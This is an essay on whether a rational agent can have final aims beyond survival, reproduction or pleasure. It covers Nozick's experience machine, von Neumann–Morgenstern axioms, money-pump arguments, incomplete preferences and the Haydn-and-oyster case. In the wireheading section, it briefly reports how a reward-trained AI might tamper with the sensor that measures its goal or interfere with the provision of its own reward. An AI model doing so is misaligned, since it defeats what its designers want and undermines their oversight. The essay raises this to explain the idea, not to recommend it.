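# Must a rational agent value only survival, reproduction and pleasure?

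## What the question asks

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about which final aims a rational agent can have. Some hold that the only possible ones are to stay alive, to reproduce, or to feel pleasure. Others hold that an agent may also want knowledge, friendship, achievement or contact with reality for their own sake, and may therefore turn down endless bliss or the longest possible life. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, because "agents can value only pleasure" can be a claim about psychology, about the rules of rational choice, or about what is good.

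### A biologist and three offers

Suppose a biologist studies how salamanders regrow limbs. She cares about her research, a few close friends, her pleasures (mostly food and sailing) and staying alive. She gets three offers and may accept at most one.

A machine would keep her in bliss until she dies by giving her whatever experiences please her most, including the experience of working out how the limbs regrow. She would not remember entering it, and she would not actually discover anything or meet anyone.

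A sealed vault would keep her alive longer than any other arrangement. She would be awake and free of pain, but she would have no work, no company and nothing to enjoy.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic would use a woman's cells to produce millions of genetic descendants, whom she would never meet. The procedure would take up the rest of her life. She would live to an ordinary age, but without her laboratory, friends or pleasure.

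Each offer works exactly as described, she knows this, and she cannot reverse her choice. If she refuses all three, she keeps her current life, which is about as pleasant as most people's. Nobody else depends on her answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, once discussed something close to the machine with the futurist Greg Stock. He recalls in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on the site Read the Sequences, that Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them, and Stock objected that they would be far more fun than the scientific work. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said that was why he would make sure never to take one. By Yudkowsky's account, the exchange surprised both men.

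The vault also resembles a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A soul in heaven must choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted, though some accept that the oyster's life becomes preferable at some point. The oyster feels a little pleasure, so the case tests the view that pleasure simply adds up over time. The vault offers no pleasure, so the length of the life could be the only reason to choose it.

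### The claims in dispute

Final value is the value that something has, or that an agent gives it, for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value something has because it helps to bring about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates one way to tell them apart, which is to keep asking what is good about a thing until there are no more answers. Suppose a biologist wants a grant to buy a microscope, and wants the microscope to see which cells divide after an amputation. Asked why she wants to see that, she may answer that she just wants to know how it works, or that finding out would please her. Much of the dispute is about whether the first answer can end the questioning.

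One thing can have both kinds of value. Yudkowsky's example is freedom from a headache, which he values in itself and can also value as a means. Many philosophers write "intrinsic value" where this account has "final value". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give a reason to keep the terms separate. Intrinsic value, in the sense that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, depends on a thing's internal properties, whereas a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end. A scientist might value a discovery as an end, for instance, even though it counts as a discovery only because of how it relates to the world and to what people already knew.

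Survivalism is the view that staying alive is the only final aim a rational agent can have, or the one that must override the rest. A parallel view replaces survival with reproduction, or more exactly with fitness, an organism's expected success in leaving copies of its genes in later generations. On a third view, the only final aims are pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Under any of these views, the biologist can keep her laboratory and her friends, provided that they serve the approved aim. But the views favour different offers (the vault, the clinic and the machine), so at most one of them can be right, and possibly none is.

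All three views conflict with the claim that an agent may have complex goods among her final aims, meaning several distinct things that she values for their own sake and that do not reduce to one quantity. The philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists of candidates, which includes knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, experiences of achievement, adventure and a good reputation. It also includes life and pleasure, so someone who accepts complex goods can still value both, but it does not include leaving genetic descendants.

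This permissive claim is modest because it does not require the biologist to refuse anything, and a colleague who understands the machine and still enters it is not a counterexample. A restrictive claim covers every rational agent, so a single rational agent with a different final aim would refute it. The weaker form of survivalism is harder to refute this way because it allows the biologist to value research for its own sake, as long as she never trades survival for it.

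### Three readings of each claim

Every one of these claims has a factual, a rational and an evaluative reading.

| Claim | Factual reading | Rational reading | Evaluative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | Agents ultimately seek only to stay alive | An agent who puts anything else first is irrational | Only staying alive is worth valuing for its own sake |
| Reproduction only | Agents ultimately seek only to leave copies of their genes | An agent with any other final aim is irrational | Only leaving copies of one's genes is worth valuing for its own sake |
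| Pleasure only | Agents ultimately seek only pleasure and the avoidance of pain | An agent with any other final aim is irrational | Only pleasure is worth valuing for its own sake |
| Complex goods too | Some agents value knowledge or friendship for its own sake | An agent can do so without being irrational | Such things are worth valuing for their own sake |

Philosophers draw a similar division for self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) separates three views. Psychological egoism says that each person's one ultimate aim is her own welfare. Ethical egoism says that she morally ought to maximise her self-interest, and rational egoism says that she ought to, without specifying that the "ought" is moral. The encyclopedia also describes a simple picture of pleasure, on which pleasure and pain explain all motivation, all practical reasons and all human value.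 Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, combined two of these claims in the opening lines of his best-known book, where he wrote that pleasure and pain determine both what people will do and what they ought to do.

If psychologists found that everyone ultimately wants only pleasure, it would not follow that wanting anything else is irrational, or that nothing else is good. Theories of how to choose are partly meant to criticise choices, so an imprudent choice is not evidence against prudence. An egoist might argue that a requirement must be able to motivate the people it applies to, so if only their own welfare can motivate them, requirements that appeal to anything else do not hold. One of several replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism is that requirements may only need to be able to motivate people as they would be if they were fully rational. In that case,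 the psychologists' finding would settle little, because we would first have to know what a fully rational person could want.

The inference is no safer when used to support the opposite view. Suppose most people prefer reality to a blissful simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this with wealth, which most people value, though it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is mistaken. A better argument is that reality matters to so many people because it is valuable, and that this is the best explanation of their preference. The strength of that argument depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

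A desire's origin is also different from its object. Perhaps infants want only their own comfort, learn that helping others brings comfort, and end up wanting to help for its own sake. Even if a soldier came to care about his comrades that way, he wants to save them when he throws himself on a grenade. The same distinction applies to desires that evolved. Elliott Sober and David Wilson argue that natural selection would have favoured parents who want their child to do well for the child's own sake, because care that depends on the parent's own distress can fail at more points, for instance when the parent notices the trouble but feels no pain. Critics reply that selection does not always supply back-up mechanisms, and that a direct desire for the child's good might be weak. On either account, reproduction explains why the parent has the motive but is not what the parent wants.

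The rational and evaluative readings also differ, and "rational" itself has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes two uses. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes. Someone lacks it if she intends to buy groceries today and believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may be perfectly coherent and still ignore strong reasons against the bet. Applied to preferences, substantive rationality would require people to prefer some things, or not to prefer them, because of what those things are. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use "rationality" only for coherence. A survivalist who calls the biologist irrational for refusing the vault therefore needs to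 explain whether her refusal conflicts with her other attitudes or whether she fails to respond to a reason for living on that outweighs all others.

Broome also gives the example of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Similarly, pleasure might be the only thing worth valuing, but the biologist has no way of knowing this and so would not be irrational to refuse the machine.

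### Well-being, preference and utility

Well-being is what is good for a person. It differs from other kinds of value. Giving money to charity, for example, may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being sorts theories of it into hedonist theories, desire theories (a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied) and objective list theories, which hold that goods such as knowledge or friendship benefit people in a way that pleasure and satisfied desire don't fully explain.

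People care about more than their own well-being. The soldier on the grenade does not seem to think he is doing himself good. The biologist might refuse the machine even if she believed it would give her the life that is best for her, because she wants the salamander problem solved or wants to remain a friend to her friends. Her refusal would then bear on the wider question of what she may rationally care about, and would not be an objection to a theory of well-being.

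A preference is a comparative attitude: she prefers one thing to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, it belongs to some particular agent, unlike the impersonal judgement that one thing is better than another. A utility function assigns numbers to options so as to represent such preferences. In its simplest form the only condition is that

u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when she finds B at least as preferable as A.

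If her ranking from best to worst is her present life, the machine, the clinic and the vault, then the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it, and so do 900, 12, 3 and 0. Neither set measures how much she would enjoy anything. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and economists came to treat preference as basic and to construct utility from it. The old meaning survives in everyday speech, where "she maximises her utility" can sound like "she maximises her pleasure". In the modern sense, she can maximise utility by refusing the machine, because she prefers her present life.

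A similar mistake makes egoism look unavoidable: counting the satisfaction of any preference as "self-interest". On that definition, it is trivially true that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade serves his own interest, because he does what he most wants to do. But it is equally true of a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade, so the term no longer distinguishes the two men. A claim that people want only pleasure has to be one that could turn out false, and experiments can test it. When the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people who felt strong empathy an easy way to end their own discomfort without helping, they helped no less.

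### Hedonism, the experience machine and wireheading

Hedonism is a family of views, each holding that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter to some question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* (2011) notes that these views would be much less unpopular if they dropped the word "only" and treated pleasure and pain as two important things among others. Psychological hedonism is the factual claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. A person can accept either view and reject the other.

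Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* contrasts accounts on which pleasure is a way of feeling with accounts on which it involves an attitude. On Chris Heathwood's attitude account, to take pleasure in something, where no bodily sensation is involved, is to desire that it be so while believing that it is. The belief can be false, so the machine could give the biologist pleasure in a discovery she never made.

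Her machine is a version of the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The device gives its users any experiences they want, but they have no contact with the real world while using it. In Nozick's original version, users plugged in for two years at a time. In 1989 he asked about plugging in for life, which makes it a choice between two whole lives. He also asked readers to set aside doubts about whether the device works. Philosophers have mostly used the case as an argument against hedonism about well-being.

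Wireheading means producing pleasure or a reward signal by directly stimulating or altering the system that registers it, rather than by getting what that system normally responds to. The word goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. Unlike Nozick's machine, an electrode can supply pleasure without any imagined discovery or friend. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading* also records a wider use of the word, for any method that maximises a good feeling while failing to bring about what people value.

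Researchers apply the term "wireheading" to artificial agents that learn from a reward signal, which need not feel anything. In an example from *Defining AI wireheading*, a system that controls the weather is rewarded for raising air pressure. It might raise the pressure, or it might tamper with whatever measures it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an advanced agent might interfere with its own reward because nothing it observes can refute the hypothesis that its designers simply wanted the reward to be sent.

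### What each kind of evidence could show

The axioms of decision theory state how preferences must fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The axioms can show whether the biologist's refusals are coherent, but not whether anyone shares her preferences or ought to. Whether a coherent preference can still be irrational because of its content is a matter for philosophical argument, as is the evaluative reading. Thought experiments contribute judgements about particular cases, which a theory of value has to explain or explain away.

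Surveys can establish how many people share those judgements and how much the wording of a case sways them. Brain stimulation studies bear on the factual reading by showing what animals and patients do when they can get a reward without its usual cause, and they may help to separate wanting something from enjoying it. Designers choose what an artificial agent optimises, so artificial agents can show which aims a capable agent could have, including aims that no evolved creature has. It would take further argument to settle whether such an agent counts as rational and whether its aims are worth having.

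## What the axioms of decision theory demand

When outcomes are certain, coherence requires little more than a ranking that doesn't run in a circle. Most real choices involve some risk, and the standard account of coherent preference under risk is expected utility theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from a few axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences. None of the axioms refers to survival, pleasure or any other aim. The biologist can satisfy all of them while refusing the machine, the vault and the clinic. The weaker form of survivalism, which only forbids trading survival for anything else, violates one of them.

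### The four axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one entry. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that she is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means that one or the other holds. XpZ is a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the theory, uses these four:

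- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. In symbols, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers her present life to the machine, she also prefers a coin toss between her present life and the vault to a coin toss between the machine and the vault.
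- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. A good enough chance of the best outcome beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance loses to it.

Demski, on the AI Alignment Forum, instead states continuity as the requirement that there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and XpZ. The two versions are equivalent given the other axioms.

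Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that, for any gambles X and Y,

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o).

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in gamble X. Each sum is an expected utility, in which each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit such a function satisfies the axioms.

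The proof uses the agent's preferences between gambles to build a utility scale. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a simple gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching simple gamble, without changing how the agent ranks the whole gamble. Every gamble is therefore equivalent to a simple gamble with some overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

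The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the probabilities can be objective chances, as they were for von Neumann and Morgenstern, or the agent's own degrees of belief.

### The bliss offer in numbers

Suppose the biologist ranks her ordinary life above the machine, and the machine above dying now. Asked about gambles, she turns out to be indifferent between entering the machine and taking a 40% chance of ordinary life with a 60% chance of death. If ordinary life has utility 1 and death 0, the machine has utility

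0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

Now suppose staying out of the machine is dangerous, perhaps because of an illness that the machine would cure. If r is the risk of death outside, staying out has an expected utility of 1 − r, and she refuses the machine as long as 1 − r is greater than 0.4. So she stays out at a 30% risk (0.7 against 0.4), goes in at an 80% risk (0.2 against 0.4), and is indifferent at exactly 60%. She is strongly attached to real research and real friends, but she will give them up if the risk of death is high enough.

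Like a simple ranking, these numbers don't measure pleasure. The machine is by far the most pleasant of the three outcomes, yet its utility is less than half that of ordinary life. The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. The utilities 70, 34 and 10 would represent her just as well as 1, 0.4 and 0, because the machine would still lie 40% of the way up from death to ordinary life. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would put the outcomes in the right order but would not represent her, because they place the machine halfway.

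Even for someone who wants only pleasure, utility need not be proportional to pleasure. If her utility is the square root of the amount of pleasure in her life, she prefers 100 units of pleasure for certain to an even chance of 300 units or none. The gamble offers more pleasure on average, 150 units, but its expected utility is about 8.7, compared with 10 for the certain option. The axioms allow this caution about pleasure.

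The biologist's utility function only summarises her preferences. Research gets a high number because she wants it, so the fact that a single function can represent all her values doesn't mean that what she "really" wants is utility.

### Survival alone, and survival first

The axioms also allow an agent to value only survival. Suppose she cares only about whether she will be alive in fifty years. Every outcome in which she is alive at that time has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, so her expected utility is her probability of surviving. She would choose the vault over any option that lowered this probability by even one in a billion, and she would not care that the vault is empty. She is as coherent as the biologist, and so is an agent whose utility is the number of her genetic descendants or the hours of pleasure in her life.

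The trouble starts when an agent enjoys other things and still gives survival absolute priority. Gustafsson has an everyday example, which goes back to the economist Armen Alchian. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a chance of the second candy bar. Put a life with research in place of the two candy bars and a life without it in place of the one. An absolute survivalist who likes research prefers

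life with research ≻ life without research ≻ death,

but prefers the life without research for certain to every gamble between the other two, even one with a 99.9999% chance of a life with research. Continuity says that some such gamble must be better than the middle outcome, so her preferences break it.

No utility function can represent her preferences. If life with research has utility 1 and death has utility 0, a gamble that gives life with research with probability p and death otherwise has expected utility p. Since she rejects all these gambles in favor of life without research, that life must have a utility greater than every p below 1, which means at least 1. But she prefers life with research, so life without it must also have a utility below 1, which is a contradiction.

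It is less clear whether that makes her irrational. Gustafsson objects that she will make a fixed sacrifice to remove an arbitrarily small risk. Suppose she faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of death and someone offers to remove it in return for a year of her research. She accepts, and she would give up the same year to remove a risk a million times smaller. The other party gets a full year of research each time and gives up almost nothing. Gustafsson calls this almost a case of pure exploitation, and he concedes that the principle it violates may be less compelling than a ban on sure losses. He also describes a rule that compares gambles first by their chance of the worst outcome, then by their chances of better ones. An agent who follows it satisfies the other three axioms and never ends up with a sure loss.

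A survivalist could reply that life is infinitely more important to her than research, so no sacrifice of research is too great for a better chance of survival. Gustafsson allows that such infinite differences might justify this behaviour, if rationality permits them. But hardly any two courses of action carry exactly the same risk of death. Walking to the laboratory is slightly more or slightly less dangerous than staying in bed, so her love of research would almost never decide anything, and she would live much like someone who cared only about survival. Permitting infinite differences also would not favour survival in particular, since someone else could give friendship the same priority over survival.

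### Circular preferences

An agent with several final values might form cyclic preferences without noticing. Gustafsson mentions one way this can happen, which Kenneth May described in 1954. The agent compares options by three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two. Suppose the biologist applies this rule to three jobs, which she ranks as follows.

| | Knowledge | Friendship | Pleasure |
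|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Field station | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Company | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The university beats the field station on knowledge and pleasure. The field station beats the company on knowledge and friendship. The company beats the university on friendship and pleasure. So she prefers the university to the field station, the field station to the company, and the company to the university.

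The classic objection to such preferences is the money pump. Suppose that she has the university job and that a dean who controls all three jobs will let her switch for $20 each time. She pays to move to the company, then to the field station, and then back to the university. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again. Gustafsson opens his book with a similar story about a professor choosing between three contracts.

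If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can defeat the dean's scheme by looking ahead. She can work out that once at the field station, she would pay to return to the university. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the university job and less money, which she likes less than the company job. So she takes the first offer, declines the second and stays at the company.

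But a dean can exploit her foresight too, by asking for the money first. She can pay $20 to keep the university job and receive no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap the university job for the field station, and if she refuses again, he will offer to swap it for the company. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the company job because she prefers it to the university. The second offer is therefore a choice between the field station and the company, and she would take the field station. That makes the first offer a choice between the field station and the university job less $20. If she prefers the university to the field station by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept the university job for nothing by refusing every offer.

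Backward reasoning often relies on the awkward assumption that the agent would choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using a series of offers that ends as soon as she makes the choice that backward reasoning recommends.

People who violate independence can also be money-pumped. Many people violate it in problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In a simple case from Gustafsson, someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing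 mixed into each. Suppose she has a two-in-three chance of getting the even bet on $3 million, and knows that if she gets the bet, someone will offer her $1 million for it before it is settled. She would accept. Her prospects are therefore worth no more to her than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the one-in-three chance of $3 million she would have without the offer. So she pays a fee now to prevent the offer, even though she could turn it down later.

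The biologist might avoid this loss by making a plan and keeping to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended such "resolute" choice, in which she decides at the outset to keep the university job and refuses every offer. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer she still prefers the company job, all things considered, so refusing it means choosing against her preference. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the company job, she escapes the money pump only by giving up her circular preferences, which suggests that they were at fault. A defender of planning can answer that an agent who foresees the loss has a reason to keep to the plan. Gustafsson thinks this reason no longer applies by the time of the last offer.

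She could also escape some versions of the money pump that replace the series of trades with a single choice among all three jobs. Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that these versions assume her preferences between pairs of jobs imply preferences over all three, but she might rank the jobs differently when all are available. Every money pump also needs some limit on how finely we describe outcomes, because otherwise we could remove any circle of preferences by describing its outcomes more finely. John Broome has argued on these grounds that coherence alone does not constrain preferences.

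Money pumps are meant to reveal a fault in the preferences, just as a contradiction reveals a fault in a set of beliefs whether or not anyone acts on it, so their rarity does not answer any of these arguments. The problem with the biologist's preferences is her rule for combining criteria. If she gave knowledge, friendship and pleasure fixed weights and added up the scores, she would still value all three for their own sake, and her preferences could never form a cycle. Coherence therefore limits how she can trade off her values but allows her to have several.

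### When there is no ranking

Some philosophers think that complex goods leave gaps in a person's preferences. In an example from *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, and it seems reasonable for her not to judge either at least as preferable as the other. The paper distinguishes two readings of this case. Her preferences may be incomplete, so that she has no ranking of the careers, which plainly violates the completeness axiom. Or they may be indeterminate, so that it is unsettled which ranking she has, which does not plainly violate it.

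A small improvement tests whether she is simply indifferent between the careers. Suppose the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year. She prefers law with the extra money to law without it, so if she was indifferent between law without it and the clarinet, transitivity implies that she should now prefer law. If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences have a gap. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that this is one of three related arguments and work out which conditions of rationality each needs to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice.

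Gustafsson defends completeness partly by arguing that it requires less than people suppose. The biologist satisfies it if, for any two possible lives, she would arrive at a ranking if she compared them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This covers cases where she hasn't thought about the options yet, but not cases where she has compared the careers carefully and still finds that neither ranks at least as high as the other.

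Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that without completeness, when an agent may have no preference between some options, a set of expected utilities replaces the single one. Suppose the biologist gives the machine a range of utilities from 0.3 to 0.5, on the scale where death is 0 and ordinary life is 1, and prefers an option only when every utility in that range ranks it higher. She then enters the machine when the risk of death outside is above 70%, has no preference between 50% and 70%, and refuses below 50%, so she still refuses at everyday levels of risk.

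Someone might still exploit the gap to take her money. Suppose she has the clarinet career and is offered the law career in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. She is then offered the clarinet career with $100 less in exchange for the law career, and again she has no preference. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the career she started with and $100 less. But nothing forces her to accept both. Gustafsson accepts that this money pump shows only that she might lose money, so he builds another in which he thinks she must lose it.

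She starts with the clarinet career and knows that up to four offers are coming. The offers end if she accepts one, and if she refuses them all, she keeps the clarinet career.

1. The clarinet career with $100 less.
2. The clarinet career with $200 less.
3. The law career.
4. The law career with $100 less.

Working back from the end, Gustafsson argues that at the fourth offer she might choose either way, since she has no preference between the clarinet and law with $100 less. Refusing the third offer would therefore be a mistake, because she might end up with law and $100 less, and she could get nothing she prefers to law by waiting. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between the clarinet with $200 less and law, and she has no preference there either. So refusing the first offer would also be a mistake, because she might end up with the clarinet and $200 less, and again she could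 get nothing she prefers by waiting. She therefore accepts it, paying $100 to keep the career she already had.

The argument depends on a rule of precaution, under which an agent must never go on to a later choice where she might accept something worse than what she can have now, unless she might also get something she prefers. Many people find the rule odd, because she could refuse the first offer and make sure that she doesn't take a worse one later.

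In *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay for AI safety researchers, Thornley (2023) turns this thought into a policy. If she has turned down an option, she will not later choose anything she likes less than it. If she has refused the clarinet with $100 less, she won't accept it with $200 less, and if she has refused law, she won't accept law with $100 less. She ends up with either the clarinet or law at full pay. She never has to act against a preference, because the policy only guides her choices between options when she has no preference between them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses formal theorems to defend the same conclusion against the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences end up following plans worse than others open to them.

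Gustafsson objects that policies like this make past choices matter too much. He thinks that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. By the fourth offer she can no longer get the law career at full pay, so her earlier refusal of it should not affect what she does now. Thornley thinks an agent can let her history break a tie that her preferences leave open, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that. People often stick to an earlier decision between two careers because they have already made it, and they lose nothing by it. Thornley is also right that the pumps are not theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is mathematical and needs no assumptions about how a rational person would act. The claim that everyone must satisfy completeness needs several, including the doubtful assumption that past choices are irrelevant.

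Gaps do cause other problems. Suppose one gamble gives her the clarinet if a coin lands heads and law if it lands tails. A second gives her law plus $100 on heads and the clarinet plus $100 on tails. The second gives her the same chance of each career, with $100 more, which is a strong reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two gambles give her. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must still prefer the second gamble. If so, an agent with gaps cannot always choose by asking what she would want once she knew the outcome.

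A person can value several things without having gaps in her ranking. The weighted scores would give the biologist a complete ranking of the three jobs. A person who wanted only pleasure could also have gaps, if she could not compare the pleasure of a hot bath with that of a good joke.

### Can an offer be too good to refuse?

So far she has been offered one lifetime of bliss in the machine. Suppose the machine could also extend her life and keep her blissful throughout. Each extra year is worth something to her, but whether enough of them would outweigh an ordinary life depends on how their values add up.

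On the simplest assumption, each year of bliss adds 0.01, and n years have a utility of 0.01n. Forty years then have the utility of 0.4 that the machine had before, a hundred years equal her ordinary life, and anything more than a hundred is better. Suppose instead that each year adds a little less than the one before, and that n years have a utility of

0.9(1 − e^(−n/50)).

The total rises towards 0.9 but never reaches it, because e^(−n/50) shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Every extra year is an improvement, but no number of years is worth as much as an ordinary life with a utility of 1.

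| Years of bliss | Utility at 0.01 a year | Utility with a ceiling of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | just under 0.90 |

For roughly the first 65 years, the agent with the ceiling values bliss more highly than the other agent does. Both satisfy the axioms, so a coherent agent may either accept or refuse a large enough offer. An agent with a ceiling might still accept. If the ceiling were 1.1, she would prefer the machine once it offered about 120 years.

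Each pattern has an unattractive consequence. Without a ceiling on utility, a tiny chance of an enormous reward can outweigh a good life that is certain. If each year of bliss adds 0.01 to her utility, the first agent would give up her ordinary life for a one-in-a-million chance of a little over 100 million years of bliss, although she would almost certainly die at once. With a ceiling, even enormous gains eventually add almost nothing. The second agent, already sure of 500 years of bliss, would refuse to exchange them for 10,000 if the exchange carried a one-in-20,000 risk of immediate death, though many people run greater risks for much less. Someone who rejects both consequences will find it hard to describe her own utilities, since they must either stay below some limit or pass every limit.

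### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart applied the first pattern to whole lives. He compared a million-year human life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with the life of an oyster-like creature that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He claimed that the oyster-like life would be better if it went on long enough, and eventually a million times better. As with the machine, if each year has a fixed positive value, however small, enough years will add up to more than any finite total.

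In Roger Crisp's later version of the thought experiment, from his 1997 guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, a soul in heaven must choose between the life of Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will compose wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The puzzle is what justifies still choosing Haydn's life when the oyster's would last millions of years.

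Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, sets out four ways to resist McTaggart. One is to deny that the oyster's pleasures add up. An oyster may want to eat now, but it doesn't think of itself as lasting, so perhaps it has one good moment after another without these forming a growing total. This reply doesn't apply to the biologist with the machine, because she does think of herself as lasting. Another is to say that the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a certain time, although it feels the same. A third is the ceiling, under which further pleasure always adds something but the total never passes a limit.

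Kraut prefers the fourth, which he traces to Plato and Aristotle. On this view, some goods belong to a higher order than others, meaning that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. He compares a student who writes a few A papers with one who writes a great many C papers. The second never becomes the better student by writing more. Kraut answers the demand for an explanation by saying that none is needed. He knows from experience what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and he knows some of the great goods of human life. He judges that no duration of the mild pleasure makes up for lacking those goods. But nobody has experienced thousands of years of mild pleasure, so he can know from experience what a moment of it is like but not what a vast quantity is worth. His judgement may be correct, but the evidence he gives is well short of what it needs.

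Mill had made a similar move in 1861 on behalf of hedonism. Earlier utilitarians seemed committed to preferring a long enough oyster's life to Haydn's, because Jeremy Bentham had measured pleasures by features such as intensity and duration. Mill held that pleasures also differ in quality. If people who know two pleasures well would not give up one of them for any quantity of the other, the first is of higher quality. He thought that, by this test, the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination are higher than those of mere sensation. Haydn's life contains these higher pleasures, so a hedonist can choose it however long the oyster lives.

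Critics have long objected that Mill can't hold this view and remain a hedonist. If a higher pleasure is better without being more pleasant, something besides pleasantness must make it better. Mill's defenders answer that a pleasure's kind, like its duration, is a feature of the pleasure itself, so on his view only pleasure has value. Even if they are right, higher pleasures don't give the biologist a reason to refuse the machine. It would supply the joy of discovery, which Mill would count as a higher pleasure, without the discovery. Kraut, who rejects the oyster's life, also holds that everything good for a person lies in her experience. Someone can therefore turn down any quantity of mild pleasure and still accept the machine.

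Superior goods raise other problems too. Suppose the soul regards Haydn's life as infinitely better than the oyster's, so that any chance of it outweighs any amount of mild pleasure. It would then give up a million certain years as an oyster for one year as an oyster plus a one-in-a-trillion chance of being Haydn. This violates continuity, as absolute priority for survival did, and Gustafsson calls such a preference fanatical. The soul can avoid this by treating Haydn's life as only finitely better and limiting how valuable the oyster's life can be, however long it lasts. But then it can't also say, as Kraut would like to, that each further year of mild pleasure adds its full value to the total.

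Anyone who ranks Haydn's life above the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, faces a further difficulty. We can imagine a row of lives running from Haydn's to the oyster's, each slightly duller than the one before. If, for a life of any length in the row, a long enough version of the next would be better, then by transitivity a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's. To avoid that conclusion, one must accept that somewhere in the row are two lives that differ only slightly in quality, where no length of the duller one is better than a certain length of the other. It is hard to believe that so small a loss in quality could outweigh an unlimited gain in length. Giving up completeness makes this easier to accept, because the longer, duller life may then be neither better nor worse than the shorter one, nor equally good.

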